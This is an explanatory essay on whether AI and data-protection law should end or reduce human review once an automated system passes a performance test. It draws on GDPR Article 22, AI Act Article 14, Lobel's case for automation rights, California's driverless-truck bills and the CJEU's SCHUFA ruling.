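# Sunset clauses for human oversight: should AI and data law reduce human review once a system passes assessment?

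## Human oversight duties and how a law could end them

Many laws require a person to check an automated system's decisions, or at least to watch the system and be able to stop it. The European Union's two main human oversight duties are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the AI Act. Legislators adopted them because automated systems make mistakes and can discriminate, and because a person whose application fails needs somebody to answer for the decision. But systems improve, and human reviewers cost money and take time. Anyone drafting or amending such a law therefore has to consider whether it should provide in advance for human oversight to be reduced or ended once a system passes a technical assessment.

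A sunset clause ends a legal rule on a set date, or when a set condition is met, unless the legislature renews it. If the rule is a duty to keep a person involved and the condition is a test result, the clause is a performance-triggered sunset. Some people would end the duty outright once a system passes the test. Others would keep a human involved whatever the result, and others would reduce human involvement in stages that officials can reverse.

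Suppose a country's benefits law required an official to review every benefit refusal before it was sent, until the system had decided 5,000 cases with an error rate below 1%. Officials would then review only 10% of refusals, so 900 of every 1,000 would go out without review. If just under 1% of refusals were wrong, about nine of those 900 would be mistaken, and the claimants would have to notice the mistakes themselves. Whether nine is a lot depends on how many mistakes officials caught when they reviewed every refusal.

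### Where the person comes in

Human oversight, in the broad sense, means any arrangement in which people can understand, check, correct or stop an automated system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects, such as by stepping in while it runs, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting its settings. Human review is narrower and means that a person checks individual decisions. An oversight duty is a legal requirement to provide either.

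The timing of human review matters a good deal. In the benefits office, review before the decision means that an official reads the claimant's file alongside the system's proposed refusal, and no letter goes out until the official agrees. Review after the decision means that the refusal takes effect first. A claimant may then ask for a person to look again, or the office may itself choose files to check. These two versions protect different people, because a claimant who doesn't know that the refusal was wrong will not ask.

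Supervisors of the system as a whole look at totals and patterns. A supervisor might notice, without opening a single application, that refusals have doubled in one region since the last software update, and switch the system off. The invented clause reduces the review of individual refusals but does not affect this kind of supervision, so it would not end human oversight entirely.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential of these arrangements, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. A later check can correct a wrong refusal, but the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

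Sterz and colleagues argue that a human overseer reduces risk only if that person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see what is going wrong, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control can fail, in their example, when a job supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A related hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

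All four conditions concern the overseer and the overseer's working situation, but the trigger in the benefits clause measures the system's accuracy. A legislature could therefore have an excellent test result and still not know whether the review it is about to cut was doing any good.

### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Although the article is worded as an individual right, Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads it as a general prohibition, under which a human must review the case before the decision becomes final unless an exception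 applies.

The regulation's text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, lists three exceptions. An organisation may rely on a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Each exception comes with safeguards, but they differ. In the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 22*, the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision apply under the contract and consent exceptions, while a law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards. Levitina describes these rights, including human intervention after the decision, as applying wherever automated decisions are lawful, which is broader than the text supports.

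Once the benefits clause's threshold is met, at least 900 of every 1,000 refusals rest solely on automated processing, and a refusal of benefits has legal effects. The clause would therefore breach Article 22 unless the benefits law authorised these automated decisions and included suitable safeguards. Such authorisation is one of several legal ways to narrow the oversight duty.

Whether Article 22 applies then depends largely on the word "solely". Under the guidelines of the European data protection authorities, which Levitina summarises, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers other information besides the system's output. Otherwise, an office could comply by paying someone to click "approve". Regulators and courts have taken a similar view. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the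 AI Act interplay*, a privacy think tank's analysis of how authorities have applied the GDPR, cites cases about exam-monitoring software in Portugal, gun licence applicants in the Netherlands and jobseekers in Austria. It concludes that a human's formal power to decide does not necessarily take a decision outside the article, and that the human also needs clear instructions or training on when to follow the system.

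So if an office's officials approve every refusal without scrutiny, its decisions may already count legally as fully automated, long before any sunset clause takes effect. The penalties can be heavy. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for a marketing trade site, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and to explain the logic involved. Levitina observes that organisations may read this duty narrowly and withhold the information whenever a human takes part in the decision. On that reading, claimants in the benefits office would learn more about the system once human review of their refusals ended.

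Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced its version with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. EU member state governments agreed their position on simplifying the wider GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has settled its position.

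### AI Act Article 14

The AI Act's oversight duty applies to "high-risk" systems rather than to particular decisions. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as benefits. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a case handler makes the decision. The AI Act therefore covers some systems that fall outside Article 22 because a human really does decide. The invented system would fall under both laws.

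Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

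None of this amounts to a duty to review every decision. When the Act was still a proposal, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that Article 14 makes the provider build in the means of oversight but leaves their use to the organisation that runs the system. The final Act addresses part of this problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, here the benefits agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the EU has given organisations more time before these high-risk duties apply.

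Article 14(5) sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone by comparing their face, voice or another bodily feature with stored records. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must each verify it separately. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. This exclusion appears in the annex text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*.

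The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators can therefore already lift a specific oversight duty by judging it disproportionate in a particular field. Even very accurate matching software does not lift the check by itself.

The rest of Article 14 likewise does not release a provider or deployer because a system has passed a test. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agency could argue that a proven system needs less of it. It would be hard to argue for no oversight at all, because the duty lasts as long as the system is in use. The article also aims in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy. The drafters therefore wanted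 human oversight even for systems that had already met a technical standard.

The Slovak Constitutional Court likewise treated testing as an additional protection in a ruling discussed by the Future of Privacy Forum. It held that the law should require extra measures when state agencies assess people automatically, and that these could include checks on the system's quality, including its error rate. A performance-triggered sunset would instead use the error rate as a reason to remove a protection.

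### Three devices called a sunset

The word "sunset" is in use for at least three legal devices, and the differences matter more than the shared name suggests.

The oldest method is an expiry date. Parliament might require human review of benefit refusals until 31 December 2030, after which the duty lapses unless parliament renews it. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, and later made most of them permanent. To keep a rule past its expiry date, its supporters have to make their case again, with whatever evidence has built up in the meantime. People can lose a protection if parliament does nothing, but everybody knows the date years ahead, so supporters and opponents can prepare.

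Unlike a sunset clause, a temporary permission keeps the rule in law while a regulator excuses somebody from it for a limited time. One example is a regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator suspends certain rules temporarily so that a company or agency can test a product. The ministry might let one benefits office stop reviewing refusals for twelve months. Unless the permission is extended, officials then go back to reviewing every refusal. Anyone who wants an extension must ask for it, and the regulator can demand to see the results.

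In a performance-triggered sunset, the safeguard lapses when the system passes its assessment. Parliament debates the clause before enacting it, perhaps years before the system exists, and no further vote or renewal application is needed when the system meets the threshold. Unless someone acts afterwards, claimants remain without a human reviewer. An expiry date or a temporary permission makes someone reconsider a rule or an exemption, whereas this kind of sunset removes a protection on the basis of a measurement alone.

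Experience with ordinary sunset clauses supports a performance-triggered sunset less than the shared name implies. Ordinary sunsets are usually defended because they stop outdated rules from surviving through inertia. A performance-triggered sunset may also remove an outdated rule, but inertia then helps keep the exemption in place. A drafter can combine the two, for instance by letting the exemption last two years and restoring full review unless the system passes again, which makes it much more like a temporary permission. No statute in force appears to end a general oversight duty automatically when a system passes a test, so the debate over such clauses is largely about drafts.

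### Five choices for the drafter

The benefits clause specifies 5,000 cases and two percentages, but it leaves most of the important matters open. Five of these would come up in any clause of this kind.

The trigger is the condition that must be met before the duty ends. An error rate below 1% over 5,000 cases allows at most 49 errors. The clause measures errors across all cases, but the people at risk are those whose claims the system refuses. If it refuses one claim in five, it makes 1,000 refusals, and all 49 errors could be among them. The system could then pass with nearly 5% of its refusals wrong.

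The clause also doesn't define what counts as an error. The easiest measure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the system, because the review already produces it. But the rate would be perfect if an official approved every decision. And since officials review only refusals, their reviews wouldn't show how many claims the system wrongly granted.

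A trigger can end the duty of human review all at once or in stages. In a staged reduction, officials first review every case before the decision takes effect, then every case afterwards, then only a sample. The benefits clause skips the second stage, in which officials would still see every refusal and the office could find out what happens when the system's decisions take effect before review.

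The clause does not say who decides whether the system has met the condition. The provider has the technical knowledge, but it is selling the system. The agency has the case files, but it saves money when reviewers leave. An independent assessor or a regulator has less at stake but depends on the provider and the agency for data. Claimants have the strongest interest in a correct answer but the least access to the evidence. The choice matters more when the definition of an error is loose, because whoever decides will end up defining it.

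The default is what the law prescribes if nobody makes a decision. Under the benefits clause, the duty shrinks automatically. Changing the clause to say that the minister *may* reduce review to 10% after publishing the results, once the system has met the threshold, would reverse that default. With the same threshold, both versions would give the same outcome if everyone agreed that the system had passed and that this was good enough. They differ when the assessor's report is late, the figures are disputed, or the minister is busy with other matters. In the meantime, claimants lose the reviewer under the automatic version, whereas the public pays to keep the reviewer under the discretionary one.

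The scope of a sunset clause depends on which system, version and task the passed test covers. A clause that refers only to "the system" could extend a pass to a later version that has never decided a case. The same label can also cover different tasks. The European Commission's public benefits heading includes a system that decides eligibility from application data, one that predicts fraud or long-term dependency, and one that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency. A good record on the first task is weak evidence of how well a system would do the other two.

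A system's performance can shift even when its software and task stay the same, because the cases or the surroundings have changed. A recession, for example, could bring in claimants with unusual work histories. Any change in performance after testing is called drift. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will keep operating under the conditions its designers expected. A drafter can limit the damage by tying the relief from human review to a named version of the system and a named benefit, but this would require a new test whenever either changes.

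The last provision is a reinstatement clause, which restores the oversight duty when stated warning signs appear, such as a jump in successful appeals or a rise in errors in the sample. The benefits clause has none, so a system that passed once could get steadily worse without the duty ever returning. Article 26 of the AI Act contains a blunter remedy, which requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suspension stops new harm, but the agency still needs officials to decide incoming claims and records to correct the refusals it has already issued. The same article requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an agency kept logs only for that minimum and discovered in the second year that its system had gone wrong early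 in the first, it would no longer have the logs of those decisions.

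## The case for ending the duty once a system passes

A human reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose the benefits system gets nine of every 1,000 refusals wrong. An official who checks them all corrects three of the nine but also overturns ten refusals that were right, leaving 16 wrong decisions instead of nine. If officials performed like that, the public would be paying for reviews that made decisions less accurate. The case for ending the duty once a system passes rests on the belief that this already happens in some fields, or soon will.

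### Lobel's automation rights

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, makes the most ambitious version of the case in *Automation Rights* (2024). She says legislators insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, and she thinks this is backwards because a worse decision-maker does the most damage there. In her view, legislators hold machines to a double standard, counting a machine's failures against it without asking how often people fail at the same task. She attributes this partly to familiar biases, such as preferring the status quo and overrating one's own performance.

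Her remedy is to compare the machine with the human on six axes. In the benefits office they would raise questions like these:

1. Current performance: how accurate, consistent, safe and fast is the system, and how do officials compare?
2. Scale and access: how many more claims could the system handle, and who would get a decision that they now go without?
3. Opacity: can a claimant get a better explanation from the software or from the official?
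4. Traceability: if refusals start going wrong, which kind of mistake will the office notice sooner?
5. Learning: how much can each be expected to improve?
6. Liability: who pays for a mistake in each case?

The comparison would change the test in the benefits clause, which sets a fixed error rate of 1%. If officials working alone got 4% of claims wrong, a system with a 2% error rate would fail the clause but do better on accuracy under Lobel's approach. If officials got only 0.5% wrong, a system with a 0.9% error rate would pass the clause despite being less accurate than the people it replaced. Lobel's approach is more sensible here. But an accuracy test covers only part of the first of the six axes, and Lobel doesn't rank them, so a drafter would have to decide what to do about a system that is more accurate than officials but harder to explain.

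The axes also leave out a comparison that a legislature needs when deciding whether to end human review. Lobel compares the machine with the human, but the legislature needs to compare the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer. A system can outperform officials who work alone and still do better with an official checking it. In one of Lobel's own examples, research by Amit Haim found that caseworkers investigating child abuse and neglect did better with the help of software. That is a good reason to use the software, but caseworkers were still involved in the investigations.

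Lobel goes well beyond ending the duty of review. Where AI outperforms people, she wants a right to demand it and a duty to use it, and in some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. The law could end the duty without prohibiting intervention. A benefits office released from the duty could still keep reviewers it found useful, whereas under a prohibition an official who noticed an obviously mistaken refusal would have to let it go out.

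Lobel's essay supports a performance-triggered sunset, because if the law should sometimes forbid human intervention, it should certainly stop requiring it in the same cases. But she proposes no trigger, default or reinstatement clause, and writes on the last page that "we have not even begun" to consider the complex design of such laws. On the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Lobel (2024) called for frameworks to mandate AI where it "consistently outperforms humans". The word "consistently" suggests a longer record than a single passed assessment.

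### The 94% figure

Lobel's main example is transport. She writes that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error, citing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and expects autonomous vehicles to reduce such crashes dramatically.

The number comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) summarises. Investigators went to the scene and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the surroundings in 2%, with the rest unknown. Driving too fast for a curve counts as a driver's decision error, so a crash on a badly designed bend could be counted in the 94%. NHTSA warns against treating the critical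 reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

High figures of this kind are common. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2013) lists a British study from 1980 that found 95% and an American one from 2001 that found 99%. But Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, called the claim misleading in January 2022, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Days later, and nearly three years before Lobel's essay appeared, NHTSA removed the claim from its materials, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

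Even with a sound figure for human error, a legislature wouldn't know how many crashes an automated driver would prevent, because the automated driver will make mistakes of its own. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), an analysis of a truck bill, cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The institute expected better perception and freedom from incapacity to prevent only about a third of the crashes that people cause. To avoid the rest, developers would have to program vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

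The 94% figure fits trucks particularly badly. NHTSA's survey covered crashes involving light vehicles, but Lobel moves directly from the figure to a dispute about heavy trucks. The committee notes that in fatal crashes in 2020, investigators recorded a driver-related factor for 32% of the large-truck drivers and 55% of the passenger-vehicle drivers. Trucking may therefore have less human error to remove than ordinary driving. The case for autonomous trucks needs direct evidence about their own crash rates, though none of this shows that they are unsafe.

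### Pilots and the autopilot

Lobel also argues that aviation settled the question long ago. Under Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums, aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She describes this as a humans-out-of-the-loop rule because pilots give up the controls when the separation is smallest.

Pilots still stay on the flight deck to watch the instruments and take over if the autopilot fails. The California committee used aircraft to argue for keeping humans involved, listing aeroplanes among the automated vehicles that have human operators on board "as a fail-safe". In the terms of Article 14 of the AI Act, this is human oversight with a stop button. Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further and argues that humans will always be in the loop, because people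 and automated systems depend on each other.

The example does support the narrower claim that regulators will sometimes require automation for a task that a machine does more steadily than a person, and will make the permission depend on measured accuracy. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a law requiring the system to calculate every award while officials continued to supervise it.

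Supervising an autopilot is itself difficult. Nanda Min Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to it working reliably, failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. People who want to end oversight can cite the pilots' failure, though the throttle's malfunction can also be used to argue for keeping it.

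### California's truck bills

California is the most useful of Lobel's examples because legislators there debated when a human can leave the vehicle. In 2023 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained human safety operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The Teamsters union sponsored the bill, and technology companies and business groups opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2024 he vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, which had passed the Assembly by 70 votes to 1, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*.

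Lobel approves of the 2023 veto. She says Newsom pointed to evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety and that a human override could make the roads more dangerous. The veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, contains neither point. Newsom wrote that the bill was unnecessary because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority to regulate these trucks. The following year, in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) relied on the DMV's draft rules, which would introduce driverless operation through a series of permits. California still barred heavy autonomous vehicles altogether, so neither veto allowed driverless trucks on the road.

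AB 2286 also set out a process for ending its own requirement. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California AB 2286 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)* (2024), would have required the DMV to report to the legislature by 2030, or five years after testing began if that was later. The DMV would have recommended removing, changing or keeping the human operator, after consulting the highway patrol, the labour agency and independent experts, among others. The legislature intended to hold a hearing after the report. The DMV could not have permitted commercial driverless trucks until at least a year after that hearing, and then only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed. This is close to the reverse of a performance-triggered sunset, because the state would have had to review the evidence but the driver would have stayed unless politicians acted.

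The committee said the choice was whether to trust the DMV to decide when a heavy vehicle could run without a person, or to give the legislature a say. After two vetoes, the decision went to the DMV. On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules allowing heavy autonomous vehicles in the state (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Teamsters sued the DMV over the rules that August (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). In the same month, Dnistran reported in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that the developers Aurora and Kodiak had received the first test permits, with a safety driver still behind the wheel.

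One feature of the older Californian law comes closer to a performance-triggered sunset than either bill did. According to the committee's 2024 summary, the DMV must approve an application for commercial operation once it finds that the manufacturer has met the rules and done enough testing to show that its vehicles are safe. Officials can add safety requirements for vehicles with no driver inside, but they can't refuse a vehicle that meets the conditions merely because they would prefer it to have a driver. Approval isn't automatic, since the company must apply and the DMV must make the finding.

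### Rules that outlive weak systems

The argument from legal inertia doesn't depend on Lobel's examples. Legislators write an oversight duty with the systems of the day in mind, and the duty stays the same as systems improve, until somebody repeals it. A politician who repeals it will be blamed for the first bad automated decision, while nobody blames a politician for a delay that already existed. The people who would gain from repeal are scattered, and many don't know that the rule affects them. So the duty can survive for years after it has stopped helping. A legislature may find it easier to set a fair test for ending the duty if it does so before anyone knows which company's product will benefit.

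One US trucking rule was written for human drivers. It requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Hayek (2026) reports in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* that the regulator did not approve the waiver, Aurora sued in early 2025, and a three-month waiver followed that October. After several extensions, the government granted a five-year exemption in October 2026.

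Three years is a long time to decide where warning lights can be placed. Still, some of the delay may have reflected doubt about whether beacons work as well as the devices the rule requires, and the head of a truckers' association complained that the exemption relaxed safety standards. The regulator also made the permission temporary, and companies must give notice before using it and report crashes that involve the beacons.

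California's rules took longer. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* that regulations covering all classes of vehicle had been in the making for eight to 13 years, depending on how one counts. Both histories show that rules can lag well behind technology. They are weaker evidence that human oversight should end automatically, since a compulsory review date, like the one in AB 2286, would also have required someone to reconsider the rules.

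### A reason to produce evidence

Good testing is expensive, and the developer usually holds most of the data. If the law requires a reviewer regardless of the results, the developer gets little from a rigorous test beyond some publicity. Under a performance-triggered sunset, customers could save the reviewers' wages once a system passed, so they would pay more for a system that had passed. The developer would then have a commercial reason to run the test and hand over the results.

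California's 2026 truck rules apply this principle through permits. A manufacturer has to test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each of the two testing phases, according to Mishra (2026), reporting for Reuters. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, according to Trucking Dive. Companies seem to think driverless operation is worth pursuing. Aurora had around 20 self-driving trucks on the road in October 2026 and was aiming for 200 driverless ones by the end of the year, according to Hayek.

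Htin makes a related argument about legal liability. Htin cites a Texas law with a "safe harbour" that protects developers from liability if they comply with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and notes that a federal telecommunications agency has recommended safe harbours to encourage safety audits. Htin supports rewards for evidence but doesn't propose ending human oversight in return for it.

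However, rewarding developers for passing gives them a reason to pass, but not necessarily to find out the truth about their systems. The Assembly committee's analysis gives examples from California's robotaxis. Companies with a testing permit had to report "disengagements", when the automation cuts out or a person has to take over, but this requirement ended once they had a deployment permit. They also treated takeovers of cars with no human inside as exempt. After a Cruise car drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, the DMV discovered that Cruise had not shown it the whole video.

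So evidence can stop coming in just when the human leaves, unless the law requires reports to continue. AB 2286 would have required them for heavy vehicles with either kind of permit. Later experience suggests that such reports are worth having. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes a statement in which the agency called this an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already suspended its freeway service and continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

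### What review costs

If an official needs 20 minutes to check a refusal, checking 1,000 refusals takes about 333 hours, and checking 10% of them takes about 33. The office could spend the other 300 hours on disputed claims, on appeals, or on people who can't manage the application form. It could also employ fewer officials, and the benefits clause would not prevent that.

Review also makes people wait. That is a poor reason to end it in the benefits office, where officials check only refusals. Claimants whom the system approves get their money at once, and the others wait a little longer for a refusal that an official might still correct. Delay is a much better reason where a human has to approve something the person needs, which is why Utah officials cite access to care in defence of their medical pilots. Lobel gives the example of people who are entitled to clear their criminal records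 but face an administrative burden in doing so, and cites Colleen Chien's argument that the state should take over that burden and automate the process.

Human review is least useful when the reviewer can't do the job. Htin imagines a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours from patterns too subtle for humans to see. A doctor required to verify its findings would have nothing to check them against. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn more generally of a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process.

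This may also harm the reviewer. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls people in this position "liability sponges" because they absorb the blame for a system they could not realistically supervise. Homendy said at a hearing covered by Spotlight PA (2026) that even ordinary drivers often watch the road less when they use hands-free systems.

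Htin proposes redesigning the reviewer's job, training people for the moments when the system fails, and making developers prove that their products are robust. Ending the duty makes more sense where redesign would cost more than the mistakes it prevented, or where no redesign would let the reviewer detect what the system detects. The tumour detector may be such a case, but a benefits refusal probably isn't, since an official can read the file.

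## The case for keeping a human whatever the test shows

Suppose a claimant gave up her job to look after her sick father. The benefits law disqualifies people who leave work without a good reason, and her employer recorded only that she resigned. The system refuses her claim, which is correct on the information in the file, so an assessor who checked the system against its files would count her case as a success.

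People who would keep a human reviewer whatever the test shows tend to have someone like her in mind. They think human oversight serves purposes that error rates don't measure, so a system's accuracy can't justify ending the duty to provide it. Their reasons concern her dignity, her chance to object, who is accountable for the refusal, and how far a legislature should trust systems that don't exist yet.

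### Dignity

Levitina warns that automated systems can overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to "mere data points". Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, trace this worry to the preparatory work for the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which contained the forerunner of the GDPR's Article 22. In 1990 the European Commission feared that powerful institutions would make decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no way to influence the result. For Lazcoz and de Hert, dignity lies in exercising that influence, so the person affected needs a human who can respond to her.

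However, European law doesn't treat a human decision as an absolute requirement, since Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and consent. If a machine's decision were degrading in itself, it is hard to see why a credit agreement would make it acceptable. Legislators may also make the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, describes a draft that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a company wouldn't have to show that full automation was the only way to reach the decision. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

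A more practical reply is that a reviewer who approves everything protects nobody's dignity. The claimant would get the same letter and probably never learn that an official had approved it. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no individual right to information about this reviewer or to contact them. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether a human's mere presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic. They suspect that people trust human decision-makers partly because human failings are familiar, and that this trust can entrench bad practices.

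The dignity argument therefore depends on what the reviewer does. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who describes a division of labour in which algorithms find patterns across many cases and human reviewers attend to the circumstances of each one. An official could attend to the claimant's circumstances by phoning her to ask why she had resigned, but could do very little for her with 20 minutes and only her file.

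### Contestation

Lazcoz and de Hert regard the right to contest a decision as the main purpose of the safeguards in Article 22(3), and human intervention and the right to express one's point of view as means to that end. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it relied on the contract exception without taking the measures Article 22(3) requires.

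The European authorities' guidelines require anyone who reviews a contested decision to consider additional information from the person affected. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the guidelines don't state the same requirement for an official who reviews a decision before it takes effect. In the benefits office, the official who checks the refusal in advance sees the employer's record, while on appeal the claimant can send a letter from her father's doctor.

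A better accuracy test would investigate a sample of claims from scratch and count the refusal of her claim as an error. The office would then have a more accurate error rate, but she would still need a way to get her money.

Levitina argues that the final arbiter of an automated decision could not logically be another layer of automation. Logic doesn't quite rule this out, because an office could build a second system that reads the doctor's letter and decides again, and it might do so well. But the second system could also misread the letter, and the claimant would still have no person with the authority to overrule the software.

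### The SCHUFA judgment

An objection is useful only if it reaches whoever determined the outcome. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

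The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, rejected that defence in case C-634/21. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but it was less clear that a score could count as a decision under Article 22. The CJEU held that a score does count when a third party "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

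Its main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally didn't have the information. OQ could have talked to a human at the bank and still not found out why she was refused.

The Court set no percentage threshold for strong reliance, and it left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring and provided adequate safeguards. Still, a benefits ministry that bought risk scores from a company and refused nearly every high-scoring claimant could face the same problem, even if an official signed each letter.

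The Court's passage on national laws that authorise automated decisions matters more for a sunset clause. Article 22 lets such laws set their own safeguards, but the Court, drawing on the GDPR's preamble, stated that these include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The Court's statement therefore supports Levitina's broad account of these rights.

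The Court also expected such laws to require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors. Like the Slovak Constitutional Court, it treated accuracy as a safeguard in addition to human intervention, so a state can't drop human intervention because a system's error rate is low. A benefits law in the EU could stop requiring human review of every refusal once the system passed its test, but it would still have to provide human intervention for claimants who asked for it.

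### Reviewing every case or only appeals

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which Lazcoz and de Hert compare with the GDPR, gave examples of human review before and after a decision takes effect. The rejection of an application for social security benefits would take effect only after a human had reviewed and validated it. Software could reject a credit card application at once, provided that a human could review the rejection afterwards. The difference makes sense because someone refused a credit card can often apply elsewhere, while a benefits claimant has only one office to apply to and may need the money for food that week.

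Review on appeal takes much less staff time. If 50 of the 900 claimants whose refusals went out unchecked appealed, and each appeal took an hour, the office would use 50 of the 300 hours it had saved. Each of them would also get three times as much attention as before, from somebody who had to consider what the claimant sent in.

Binns objects that appeals put the burden on the person affected and favour people who already have resources. This objection is serious, because if three of the nine people whom the system wrongly refused appealed and won, the other six would go without, and they might include people who were too ill to write or didn't understand the letter. Binns also objects that appeals expose only wrongful refusals, since nobody complains about receiving money by mistake. But routine review in the benefits office wouldn't catch mistaken payments either, because officials there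 see only refusals.

But if officials checked every refusal and caught only three of the nine mistakes, routine review would correct no more mistakes than appeals did, though it might help different people. This argument for routine review therefore depends on accuracy, specifically on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

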